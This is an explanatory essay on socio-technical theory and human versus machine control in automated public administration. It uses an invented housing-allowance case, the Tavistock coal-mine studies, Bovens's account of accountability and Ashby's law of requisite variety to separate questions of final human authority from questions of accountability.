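# Human and machine control in automated administration: socio-technical theory and the question of final human authority

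## What the question is and the terms it needs

Public agencies have processed claims, taxes and permits by computer for decades. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, score them, draft decisions and sometimes carry them out. Socio-technical theory is a branch of organisational research that treats the people and technology in such an agency as one system, whose results neither produces alone. On this view, an agency's use of AI raises two questions. The question of authority is who has, or should have, the final say on a decision. The question of accountability is whether anyone still answers for a decision when machines have carried out most of the steps. The two are easy to confuse, so an invented case will help to distinguish them.

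### One claim, from form to appeal

Joan Pruitt, a school cook whose hours have fallen, applies to her city's benefits agency for a housing allowance. She declares earnings of 1,180 euros a month, which is below the allowance's limit of 1,500. But in March the school also paid her 900 euros in wages it had owed her since the autumn, so the tax authority's record for that month shows 2,080.

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
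|---|---|---|
| Intake | Joan fills in an online form and uploads her payslips. Software checks for empty fields and copies the figures into a file. | Claimant, then machine |
| Data matching | A program compares her declared earnings with the tax record for March and flags a gap of 900 euros. | Machine |
| Risk score | A statistical model trained on earlier cases rates the claim 71 out of 100. Any score above 60 marks a claim as suspect. | Machine |
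| Draft decision | A language model writes a refusal on the ground of undeclared income. | Machine |
| Approval | An official with forty drafts to clear that day reads the summary and approves it. | Person |
| Letter | The case system sends the refusal and closes the file. | Machine |
| Appeal | Joan objects. An appeals officer telephones the school, learns about the back pay and grants the allowance. | Person |

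People also decided how the machine steps would work, though none of them has ever heard of Joan Pruitt. A legislature fixed the income limit, a manager set the threshold at 60, a contractor wrote the matching rule to check a single month, and someone chose the old cases used to train the model.

The machines also differ in kind. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five classes according to what each makes possible for officials and citizens. The matching program is "hand-coded", meaning that a person wrote its rule, and a competent reader of the code could find the single-month error. The risk model is "glass-box" if experts can inspect what it has learned and "black-box" if they cannot. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a glass-box model, a logistic regression that scores families from 1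 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The drafting model is "general-purpose", which usually means that an outside company trained it on broad material and the agency has limited control over it. The fifth class is "agentic" systems, which act over a series of steps. These differences affect what an official could have checked, but researchers often overlook them. In a sample of 91 prominent papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

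### The agency as a socio-technical system

A socio-technical system is an organisation seen as people and technology that work together to produce its results. The idea goes back to studies of British coal mining by the Tavistock Institute in London around 1950. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, review the literature since then and describe a social subsystem (people, their relationships, values and structure), a technical subsystem (tools, techniques and tasks) and an environment that affects both.

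In Joan's case, the official, the daily workload and the office's habits are part of the social side, and the matching program and the models are part of the technical side. The benefit law and the tax authority's records come from the environment. The fault is hard to find in any one of these. The tax record was accurate, the program followed its rule, and the official might well have noticed the back pay if the payslips had been on the screen and there had been ten minutes to look at them.

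The theory's main design principle, joint optimization, is that the social and technical sides should be designed together, because improving one alone can make the whole system worse. If the agency had bought a faster drafting model and changed nothing else, the same official would have faced sixty drafts that day instead of forty.

### Discretion, autonomy and the last word

Discretion is an official's freedom under the rules to choose between lawful outcomes. The limit of 1,500 euros allows none, but suppose the law also lets officials disregard irregular earnings where counting them would be unfair. The appeals officer used that discretion. The approving official had it too, but nothing in the draft drew attention to it.

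Operational autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out steps without a human approving each one. It implies neither moral agency nor legal standing, and it has little to do with how intelligent the system is. The program that sends the letters has more operational autonomy than the language model, because a person must approve the model's drafts before they are used.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with tools, under permissions someone has granted. Joan's agency would have one if it gave a single system access to the tax database, the case files and the outgoing mail and instructed it to resolve claims. Such a system might query the record, write to the school or refuse the claim, in an order no programmer had fixed. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight then has to move from judging single outputs afterwards to watching and interrupting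 a process while it runs. Their example from government, Estonia's Bürokratt, is still an early one. It is a hand-coded chatbot to which its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's data systems.

Two common phrases describe a person's role in automated decisions. A human *in the loop* approves each decision, as the official does with Joan's refusal. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene, like a supervisor who watches a day's automatic payments on a dashboard and can halt them. Usage varies somewhat. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "in the loop" as a capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which is weaker than requiring approval. The guidelines add that even this capability is often neither possible nor desirable.

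Final authority is the power to settle a decision, including the power to reverse what a machine has done. Who holds it depends on the stage. Nothing leaves the agency without the official's approval, but the appeals officer can overturn the official, and a court could overturn the appeals officer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, illustrates this power in practice in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Operators should be able to override, suspend or disregard an output, and their task descriptions should mention overriding explicitly. They should also be able to stop the whole system without risking reprisals.

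An official can have this power on paper without using it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Accepting an output for that reason is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without adequate checking. Joan's official may therefore have held final authority over her claim without exercising it.

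### What it means to be accountable

The standard narrow definition of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

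This definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation. An agency that publishes its scoring model on a website is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum can question it about the model. Consulting claimants before the agency buys the model is participation, not accountability, because accountability concerns past conduct. The definition requires only that consequences be possible. They may be informal, such as damage to a career, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

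A forum that looks into a large organisation often cannot tell who contributed what. This is called the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways around it: the forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor; call on the highest official, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates internally; hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair; or judge each person by their own contribution. A court that annuls Joan's refusal can treat the agency as the actor, without deciding whether the manager, the contractor or the official was most at fault.

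Accountability in this sense is separate from moral responsibility, which concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame, given what they knew and could have done. The official with forty drafts may deserve little blame and still have to explain the approval to a supervisor. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) discuss a similar case, in which a public employee ranks job candidates with rating software because her managers encourage it and she has neither the time nor the training to do otherwise. She can give her reasons honestly, but they will not satisfy anyone who knows the software's limits, and punishing her would not make up for the lack of an adequate justification.

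Loi and Spielkamp include responsibility in their definition of accountability, along with answerability and exposure to sanctions in a broad sense. Bovens does not. The difference matters when nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's error, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Part of accountability is then automatically missing under Loi and Spielkamp's definition. Under Bovens's, a forum may still be able to make the agency explain itself, and whether it can is an empirical question. Bovens's definition is more useful for testing whether automation removes accountability, because it does not settle the answer in advance.

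Legal liability is exposure to a remedy or penalty under the law. It often accompanies accountability, but either can occur alone. Bovens counts ombudsmen as accountability forums even though many cannot impose formal sanctions. He also noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal liability, so an agency that no criminal court could convict might still have to answer to parliament for its conduct.

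Causal control is the power to bring about or prevent an outcome. The single-month matching rule was a major cause of Joan's refusal, but no forum can question a rule. A minister who had no part in the refusal may have to answer for it in parliament. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, budgets and laws also direct what officials do, without requiring anyone to explain their conduct to a forum.

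### What "co-regulation" means

In human-AI co-regulation, people and AI systems share the work of keeping an institution's results within acceptable bounds. For Joan's agency, the bounds might be maximum rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. The matching program finds undeclared earnings that officials would miss among thousands of files, and the appeals officer recognises back pay, which the program cannot do. "Regulation" here has roughly the broad sense used in Clarke's *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), where it means control over the behaviour of entities and includes devices such as the governor on a steam engine.

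Clarke uses "co-regulation" itself differently, to mean a way of making rules. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) also uses it this way. Under the agreement, a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as businesses, employers and unions, or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. Clarke recommends a scheme of this type for AI, with enforceable codes negotiated by all the affected groups. In these schemes, organisations of people share the work, and AI is the subject of the rules they make.

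In education, "co-regulation" has yet another meaning. *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) uses it for episodes in which one learner temporarily supports another's planning and self-monitoring. In *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), "hybrid" refers to a mix of two ways in which students regulate each other's work, so the term is further from the administrative sense than it sounds. The study randomly assigned 71 students to small groups with or without an AI assistant that prompted discussion. Hybrid episodes, in which one student guided another while the group also regulated itself jointly, made up 85% of the total in groups with the assistant and 6% in groups without it. The researchers left the assistant's own messages out of the analysis.

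"Human-AI co-regulation" is not yet an established term, and even learning researchers disagree about the wording. Nguyen, in *Human-AI Shared Regulation for Hybrid Intelligence in Learning and Teaching*, prefers "shared regulation". *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) rejects the idea that generative AI is a co-regulating partner, because AI cannot take responsibility for the process. That objection is reasonable where "co-regulation" implies a full partner. The administrative sense of the term does not require an AI system to bear responsibility, since a program can help an agency limit errors while people remain responsible.

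### Two separate claims

The authority claim is that human judgement is (the descriptive part) or should be (the normative part) the final authority over administrative decisions. Either part can be true without the other. If officials approve every draft without reading it, for example, human judgement decides little, whether or not it should have final authority.

The accountability claim is that operational autonomy entails a loss of human accountability, meaning that once a system carries out its steps without human approval of each, people no longer answer for the results as they did before. "Entails" makes this claim stronger than the view of Loi and Spielkamp. They think poor delegation to machines endangers accountability, but they do not conclude that the people who delegate stop being accountable, since the delegation is still their own act. Evidence that automation makes accountability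 harder to secure would support their view but would not establish the stronger claim.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose Joan's agency drops the approval step, and a statute makes the director answer for every automated refusal to a tribunal that has full access to the logs and can award damages. If people there answer for refusals as fully as before, the accountability claim is false, but it could still be true that Joan was owed a decision by a human being.

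Suppose automation does leave fewer people to answer for mistakes, as the accountability claim holds. A defender of automation could accept this and still reject the authority claim, arguing that far fewer wrongful refusals would justify the loss of accountability.

Human authority does not guarantee accountability either. If an agency's staff settled every claim by hand but kept no records and allowed no appeal, they would control every decision without answering to anyone. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, asks whether a human's presence alone implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

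Arguments from one claim to the other usually also need the premise that people can answer only for decisions they had the power to settle. That premise needs its own defence, because a minister who answers to parliament for a refusal letter they never saw is at least an apparent exception.

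## How the coal-mine studies gave rise to socio-technical theory

In the late 1940s coal was Britain's main source of energy, but the newly nationalised mines were not producing enough. Output had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute attributed part of the problem to how the mines had organised work around the new machines. Socio-technical theory grew out of that diagnosis and the example of one seam where the miners had organised the work differently.

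### One man, one task

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners carried out the whole cycle of getting coal and managed themselves. Longwall mining, in which many men work a single long coal face with machines, ended this. The conventional longwall cycle took three shifts, one to get the coal and two to prepare the face and move the equipment, and each miner had a single task. Nobody at the face was responsible for the whole cycle any longer, so supervisors had to coordinate the tasks and shifts from outside. Trist (1981) writes in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that their control became coercive.

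Eric Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock, and his fellow researcher Ken Bamforth had been a miner. Their 1951 paper on conventional longwall working was based on observation and interviews. According to Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022), in *Humanizing work in the digital age*, the 1951 paper's main insight was that the same technology can be used with different forms of social organisation. The longwall machinery did not require one-man jobs under close supervision, and a mine would work well only if the men's organisation and the machinery were designed together.

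Bamforth had seen that choice made at the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Better roof control allowed the colliery to mine a new seam, the Haighmoor, with short faces. The area general manager devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff it. They worked in groups that swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. They said they had adapted this arrangement from the days before mechanisation. Trist recalls low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity, though he gives no figures for the seam.

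The Divisional Board, a regional arm of the National Coal Board, refused to let this research continue and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor groups in the 1951 paper. It argued that publicity would raise false hopes, because such groups might suit short faces but would never work on longwalls, the usual layout. Trist believes the board also feared losing power to the groups when it was tightening managerial control. Researchers could test the board's technical objection about longwalls.

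### Two coal faces in Durham

They got the chance in the mid-1950s in north-west Durham, where the regional board and the miners' union both welcomed the research. Miners there were working the same low seam under several systems. Under the conventional system, as McLennan summarises it in *British Coal Industries*, each shift had fixed responsibilities, miners had specialised roles, separate tasks were paid separately, and management coordinated the work. Under the "composite" system, groups of 40 to 50 men exchanged jobs, arranged their own shifts and worked out a pay system they thought fair.

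Trist reports that output under composite working was 25% higher than on a comparison face, at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absenteeism. Only one man left the composite faces in two years. Trist describes the two faces as alike in conditions, equipment and personnel, and different only in how work was organised.

Groups of up to 50 men ran a longwall themselves, which refutes the Divisional Board's technical objection that this was impossible. The comparison also counts against technological determinism, the view that machinery determines how people must organise around it, because the same machinery was used under two different work arrangements.

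The 25% figure is much weaker evidence of what self-regulating groups would achieve elsewhere. It comes from one matched pair of faces. The researchers found the composite system already in place, so they could not assign miners to it at random, and men who take to such a system may differ from other miners in ways that matching misses. "Work organisation" also covered several differences. The composite miners had more control over their work, but they also had broader skills, rotated shifts and were paid differently. A miner paid a separate rate for each task has little reason to help with somebody else's, and changing the pay system might alter that even under an ordinary supervisor.

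Evidence from another industry came from the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, which A. K. Rice of the Tavistock visited in 1953. Through an interpreter, he mentioned the idea of making a group of workers responsible for a group of looms. The weavers came back the next day with their own scheme and asked management for permission to try it. Guest and colleagues report that job satisfaction rose, as did the quality and quantity of the cloth. The weavers' initiative makes it harder to credit the idea to the researchers alone, although Rice, like Trist, was studying a method he favoured.

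### Principles of control

The Tavistock researchers at first spoke of finding the best "match" between people and equipment. In the 1960s Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, restated this as joint optimization. He argued that equipment obeys the laws of nature while workers have purposes of their own, yet neither can turn an input into an output without the other. A designer therefore has to compare combinations of people and equipment. The best machine for an office of specialists may be a poor one for an office of generalists, and a designer who chooses the machine first may never consider the better pairing.

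Trist names two outcomes, economic performance and job satisfaction, and expects a good fit to raise both, as it apparently did in Durham. When the two conflict, joint optimization alone does not determine how to weigh one against the other.

A second principle is internal regulation. The basic unit of design is the work group and its whole task, and the group corrects its own deviations instead of waiting for a supervisor to correct each member. Socio-technical analysts call a deviation from the expected standard a *variance*. They list the steps that change the material or product, identify the variances that most affect output, quality or cost, and record in a table who controls each one. Trist argues that group members can usually control more variances together than as individuals who each report to an outside supervisor.

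Emery distinguished two ways for an organisation to hold spare capacity. With *redundancy of parts*, it divides work into jobs so simple that it can cheaply replace anyone who leaves. With *redundancy of functions*, each person can do more than the day's work requires, so the group can rearrange itself when something unexpected happens. A benefits agency that relied on redundancy of parts would have many clerks who each check one field of a form. If it relied on redundancy of functions, the same official could take in a claim, query an employer and reconsider a refusal. Redundancy of functions costs more in training, but Emery thought it worth the expense where conditions change quickly and unpredictably.

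Under this scheme, supervisors work at the group's boundary. They secure supplies, deal with neighbouring departments and keep outside disturbances away, so that the group can manage what happens inside. At the Standard Motor Company in Coventry in the early 1950s, which the American researcher Seymour Melman studied, 70 foremen were enough for 12,000 workers.

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock, condensed the approach into nine design principles in 1976. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, sets them out, and three bear directly on control:

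- *Minimal critical specification*: designers should specify what is essential and nothing more. In practice this often means giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them.
- *Control of variances near their source*: if a group cannot eliminate a deviation, the people who encounter it should deal with it, and not a separate supervisory group.
- *Information flow*: information should go first to the place where someone needs it in order to act. A group should see figures on its own performance before management does.

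Joan Pruitt's back pay was a variance in this sense, and nobody dealt with it until the appeal. Under Cherns's second principle, the official who approves the drafts would correct it, and under the third, that official would have Joan's payslips on screen. The official would also be among the first to learn how many of the refusals fail on appeal.

Minimal critical specification is harder to carry over to administration. A mining group could mine coal in any safe way it chose, because a tonne was worth the same however the men divided the work. But if each team in a benefits office chose its own way of counting irregular earnings, two claimants with identical circumstances could get different decisions. More of the method is therefore "essential" in an agency than in a mine, and the principle includes no test of how much.

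### Free in method, answerable for output

None of these groups was independent of its employer. Trist writes that a group inside an organisation can only be conditionally autonomous. The work groups at Standard Motor, some with 500 members, decided how to deploy their members, but they negotiated a bonus that depended on how many products they made in a given time. At Volvo's Kalmar plant, where groups began assembling whole cars in the 1970s, each group had to set production objectives that management would accept. Mumford notes that negotiation replaced orders as the managers' main tool, and that managers found it difficult.

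In Bovens's terms, the group was an actor and management was its forum, which could ask why output had fallen and let the bonus fall too. The miners and car workers had something like operational autonomy, because nobody approved each step, but they still answered for the result. Their case shows that accountability does not always require approval of every step.

The Tavistock studies do not show that the same holds when a machine takes the steps, because the autonomous workers in all of them were human. A miner could explain why work at the coal face had fallen behind, could argue that the target was unreasonable, and had wages to lose. None of this is true of the program that closed Joan's file. If nobody approves its steps, some person or organisation has to answer in its place, and the studies offer no evidence about how well that works.

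Mumford usefully distinguishes *semi-autonomous* groups, which have the authority to make decisions but may lack the means, such as a good information system, from *self-managing* groups, which have both. Joan's official could reject a draft but did not have the payslips to check it against, and so was at best semi-autonomous.

### Why so few organisations adopted it

Few other mines copied composite working, although it reportedly produced more coal with fewer accidents. When the Tavistock team sent its Durham report to the National Coal Board in 1958, the board did not dispute the results. By Trist's account, it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset relations with the union, whose national executive never replied to the report. In the East Midlands, an area manager had earlier introduced self-regulating groups of 20 to 25 men, all on the same day wage, and had begun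 to extend the system to six pits. The regional union then negotiated special pay for men who operated new equipment, which divided the groups, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

Accounts of what happened in Ahmedabad differ. Mumford writes that the old methods had returned by 1963 because a new management was reluctant to give up power. Guest and colleagues cite a 1970 follow-up study that found group working intact in the first experimental mill, weaker in two others and gone from a fourth. The follow-up is the better guide because it distinguished between the mills and fits Trist's report that the automatic loom sheds kept the method while the others drifted back. Other companies' mills did not adopt group working. When Trist asked about this in 1976, the leader of the city's textile union told him that the owners "did not want to share the power".

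The approach had its most favourable trial in Norway, where the national confederations of employers and unions jointly sponsored research into workplace democracy in the 1960s. The researchers first studied the worker directors who by law sat on the boards of certain companies, and found that they had no effect on alienation or performance on the shop floor. Their votes on the board had not changed who controlled the daily work. The researchers then helped to redesign work in four field experiments. Three of these lasted, but Norwegian industry in general did not adopt the changes. Sweden, where firms were struggling to fill dull jobs, had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects by 1973.

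Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania later examined a very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, and found that two were still running. Layoffs had broken up some teams, and others faded after the person who started them left, however well they had done economically.

Trist attributes much of this to managers who would not share power. He also suspects unconscious envy of the innovators, which would be hard to confirm or refute from any mine's records. The explanation from power has better support, including the Divisional Board's conduct and the union leader's answer. It also fits Wray's argument in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that the miners' group-work differed from modern "teamwork" in the balance of power at the workplace. Many unions also opposed self-regulating groups, which they saw as a threat to their own influence.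 At an American coal mine in the 1970s, management agreed to extend an experiment to the whole mine, but the workers narrowly voted it down, partly because some inexperienced recruits had won places in the experimental section at the top rate of pay.

Perhaps the early successes depended on committed researchers and sympathetic managers and could not last without them. Guest and colleagues cite critics who thought the evidence too weak to rule this out. Frank Heller objected that much action research, in which researchers help bring about the change they study, involved plenty of action but produced little data, and was hard to generalise from. Other critics doubted the studies' academic rigour or whether the changes would last once the people who had led them left.

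It is also unclear how often anyone tried joint optimization. A 1982 review of 134 experiments in the United States found that 53% involved autonomous work groups and only 16% changed the technology, apparently with the least success. Guest and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of social scientists, who knew how to redesign teams but not machines. (The Dutch researcher de Sitter later called the separation of social from technical systems artificial.) Most of the evidence therefore concerns new ways of organising people around unchanged equipment. An agency that installs a risk model without redesigning its officials' jobs makes the opposite omission, and it cannot learn from those experiments what a joint design would have achieved.

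### Mumford and the office computer

Enid Mumford, a professor at Manchester University, applied the approach to computers from the 1960s. Her projects in the 1970s mostly concerned clerks whose employers were introducing systems for sales accounts, stock control or invoicing. Before a system was installed, its future users formed a design group, with systems analysts as technical advisers, and rethought their department's jobs and procedures. One of the largest projects was XSEL, an early expert system at the Digital Equipment Corporation in the United States. As Mumford explains in *Socio-Technical Design*, XSEL helped sales staff to configure computers, and future users took part in its design.

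This is the closest the early tradition came to the situation of a modern agency. A design group at Joan's agency could have asked what officials would need to see before approving a refusal, and how many drafts one person could properly read in a day, while the answers could still affect what the agency bought. Mumford reports that the organisations implemented her projects successfully, but she led the projects she was reporting on, and her history includes no comparison like Trist's for Durham.

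Mumford wrote that socio-technical design "moved from success to failure". Employers had taken it up in the 1970s largely because labour was scarce and they were afraid of losing staff. In the 1980s recession ended the shortages, firms turned to cutting costs, and many used computers to make clerical work more routine. The movement's international council disbanded at the start of that decade without having trained successors. Mumford did not conclude that the principles were mistaken, and she expected them to survive in some places and to spread again mainly where employers needed skilled people and had to work to keep them.

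Her explanation matters for public agencies because it ties staff influence over technology to their bargaining position. An agency that can easily replace its officials, or hopes to replace them with software, has less reason to invite them into the design group, even if their knowledge of unusual cases would improve the system.

### Does the theory fit a public agency?

In 1959 Emery proposed limiting the term "socio-technical" to *operative* institutions, which depend directly on material means for their output. He excluded *regulative* institutions, which are mainly concerned with people's values and norms, the power and position of interest groups, or the social structure itself. A regulative institution might still use technology as an aid, and might contain subsidiary systems that were socio-technical.

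Trist, who reports the distinction, adds that some institutions are mixed. Hospitals treat bodies with equipment and also care for people, which he thinks accounts for some of their more complicated dilemmas. He gives a prison with both electronic surveillance and a therapeutic community as an example of outright conflict. In the same paper, he lists public agencies alongside corporations as organisations that socio-technical research can study.

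A benefits agency is also mixed. Taking in forms, matching records and sending payments are operative work, and the theory applies to them much as it does to a mine or an invoicing department. Deciding whether someone has concealed income, or whether an exception would be fair, enforces a norm and settles a person's standing with the state. For these decisions, the agency has no measure of output comparable to tonnes of coal. If Joan's office issued 25% more decisions with half the sick leave, nobody could tell from those figures whether it was doing its job better, because the extra decisions might be wrong.

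Socio-technical theory can help an agency find where errors arise and who can correct them, but it doesn't establish which errors matter most or how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment. Legislators and courts have to set those standards, and a self-regulating team has no authority to change them for the sake of a smoother workflow.

The standard outcomes of socio-technical design are economic performance, which matters to the employer, and job satisfaction, which matters to the staff. They also leave out the people affected by administrative decisions. Trist's method of analysis covers suppliers and users outside the work group, but it treats them as neighbouring systems whose demands affect the work. A new procedure could therefore satisfy both management and officials while wrongful refusals increased, particularly if few claimants appealed.

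Mumford saw part of this problem. In 2006 she wrote that the approach should give priority to the rights and needs not only of employees but also of people without paid work who "rely on the state for security". Designers would then have to consider Joan's interests, but they would not necessarily have to include her, since Mumford's rule about taking part in decisions still refers to employees. A design group on Mumford's model would include the official who has forty drafts to clear and knows how the refusals go out, but nobody who has received a refusal.

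## How control is divided between people and machines

The Tavistock researchers expected work groups to correct deviations themselves, but did not work out how many different responses a group would need. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby approached that problem through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. The limit is the same for people and programs, so an agency can use it when dividing control between them.

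### Ashby's law in bits

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The outcome is the cell where the two meet. A good regulator keeps the outcome the same whatever the disturbance, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature.

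If no outcome occurs twice in the same column, different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response. A regulator with *c* responses can then bring at most *c* disturbances to the same outcome, so if there are *r* disturbances, at least *r/c* different outcomes must remain. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, no strategy leaves fewer than three outcomes.

Ashby prefers to measure variety in logarithms. In base 2 the unit is the bit, which is one yes-or-no distinction, so 8 possibilities make 3 bits and 64 make 6. Division becomes subtraction:

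outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

Suppose Joan Pruitt's city replaces its housing allowance with a graded one. Each of 64 kinds of claim entitles the claimant to a different monthly sum, from 0 to 630 euros in steps of 10. The outcome is the sum a claimant is due minus the sum the agency pays. Any given payment would produce a different outcome for each kind of claim, so the assumption holds.

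| Responses available | Regulator variety | Least outcome variety | Gaps in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, or approve at a flat 320 euros | 1 bit | 5 bits (32 outcomes) | 0 to 310 euros short |
| A machine chooses among 16 payments, from 0 to 600 euros in steps of 40 | 4 bits | 2 bits (4 outcomes) | 0, 10, 20 or 30 euros short |
| An official can also add 0, 10, 20 or 30 euros to each of the 16 | 6 bits | 0 bits (1 outcome) | None |

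In this example, the official's four variations close the gap, but a machine with 64 payment levels would do so equally well, so Ashby's law gives no reason to prefer a person.

A bound of zero also does not guarantee good decisions. If the agency paid every claimant 100 euros too little, the outcomes would have no variety but would all be wrong. The official also has to know which sum each claim needs. An official who added one of the four sums at random would leave seven different gaps, from 30 euros short to 30 euros over, whereas the machine alone left four. Ashby's more general formula covers this case by excluding any variety in the responses that does not depend on the disturbance. This removes the official's 2 bits, so the bound returns to 2 bits. In Ashby's terms, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

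The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column often fails, because one response may suit many disturbances. Ashby allows for this by lowering the bound by log *k* when each outcome occurs *k* times in a column. Suppose the statute grants a flat allowance to 32 of the 64 kinds of claim and nothing to the rest. Approval is then right for 32 kinds and wrong for 32, so *k* is 32 and log *k* is 5 bits. The bound is 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, and approving and rejecting are enough to decide every claim correctly.

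Critics of the law of requisite variety cite cases in which a simple controller copes with complex surroundings. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and escapes poisons. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and thinks that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss other ways to control a system. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns only how items can be arranged in a table. The criticism weakens the argument that claimants are so diverse that only people can decide their claims. That argument needs evidence that the statute requires different treatment for those claimants, and that no program could tell them apart.

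Joan's own claim needed only an approval, so the official was short of information and had responses enough.

### Controllability and the control cycle

Ashby takes the disturbances as given. An organisation causes many of its own, according to the Dutch researchers de Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar (1997), in *From Complex Organizations with Simple Jobs to Simple Organizations with Complex Jobs*. When work passes through many specialised departments, every handover is another chance for something to go wrong. They define *controllability*, the ability to achieve a range of objectives, with a ratio based on Ashby's work:

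controllability = f (available opportunities for process variation ÷ variation required)

De Sitter and colleagues do not specify the function f or say how to measure either quantity, so the ratio cannot produce a score. It does show that an organisation can improve its control by reducing how much control it needs. The insurer Nationale-Nederlanden, for example, replaced its separate fire, motor and travel insurance departments with regional teams that each handled every type of policy for their own set of brokers. De Sitter and colleagues say such restructuring can remove up to 80% of control problems, a figure they attribute to experience without giving data.

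They would therefore have an agency simplify its workflow, then allocate control and choose technology to fit. They observe that firms often add new control systems to an unchanged workflow, spend heavily on information technology and see little improvement. For Joan's agency, simplification might mean a separate team for irregular earnings, or a tax record that labels back pay so the matching program stops flagging it.

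The same concern with structure leads de Sitter and colleagues, who themselves work in the socio-technical tradition, to criticise joint optimization. They argue that a "social subsystem" of people and attitudes and a "technical subsystem" of telephones and machines are the wrong units, because every working function is both social and technical. They also object to the usual method, in which designers list the pluses and minuses of separate social and technical designs and then look for the best match. This method does not explain how the two are supposed to fit together, and they argue that nobody can design a whole by starting from its parts.

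This objection is stronger against the method than against the aim. Someone who designs a whole service from the start still has to avoid speeding up the machines in ways that make things worse for the officials. But the objection fits Joan's case, where the fault was a missing connection between the payslips and the person who signed.

To find such faults, de Sitter and colleagues divide control into a cycle of four functions: sensing the state of the process, judging each aspect of it, judging the aspects together, and selecting an action. An organisation can give all four to one person or team, or divide them among several people and machines, and Joan's agency did both at different stages.

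| Function | First decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The matching program reads the declared earnings and the tax record for March | The officer reads Joan's objection and telephones the school |
| Judging each aspect | The program flags a gap of 900 euros, and the risk model returns a score of 71 | The officer establishes that the 900 euros was back pay |
| Judging the whole | The language model drafts a refusal for undeclared income | The officer considers whether it would be fair to count the back pay |
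| Selecting an action | The official approves the draft | The officer grants the allowance |

According to de Sitter and colleagues, dividing the cycle makes information worse. To be effective, control information has to match the facts, arrive soon after the event, cover all the current conditions and draw on relevant experience. Each handover puts some of these qualities at risk. Their guiding principle is "unity of time, place, and action", and they illustrate it with a team in a tobacco factory that collected its own quality data, diagnosed problems and decided whether to intervene or call for help. In Joan's case, the appeals officer could carry out the whole cycle, but only after the refusal had gone out.

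A public agency also has reasons to keep some functions separate. An official who collected the evidence, judged it and authorised the payment alone could more easily favour a friend. Appeals also require separation, because a second person has to review the case. Dividing control has the drawback that the Dutch principle identifies, but an agency may sometimes have good reason to accept it.

The evidence for the approach comes from organisations that have used it, which by 1997 included more than 50 Dutch firms and public institutions. At Zilverstad, a silverware maker with about 70 employees, four self-managing teams replaced the functional departments. Within 18 months the share of reliable deliveries rose from 40% to 85%, and productivity rose by 20%. But the owners had also changed the firm's products and markets, and de Sitter and colleagues concede that other factors could always explain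 such a success. They do not regard the growing number of examples as proof that the approach is valid.

### What a signature controls

When machines do the sensing and judging and an official only signs, the official still controls whether the letter goes out and can catch errors visible in the summary, such as a wrong name or a sum that does not add up. If the procedure allows it, the official can also hold the file and ask for more documents, taking back part of the sensing from the machines.

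An official who only signs off on a summary cannot correct for facts it leaves out. If the system sends refusals for approval but pays other claims automatically, the official has no control over wrongful payments either. Rejecting a draft refusal may only delay it if the system then passes the same draft to a colleague.

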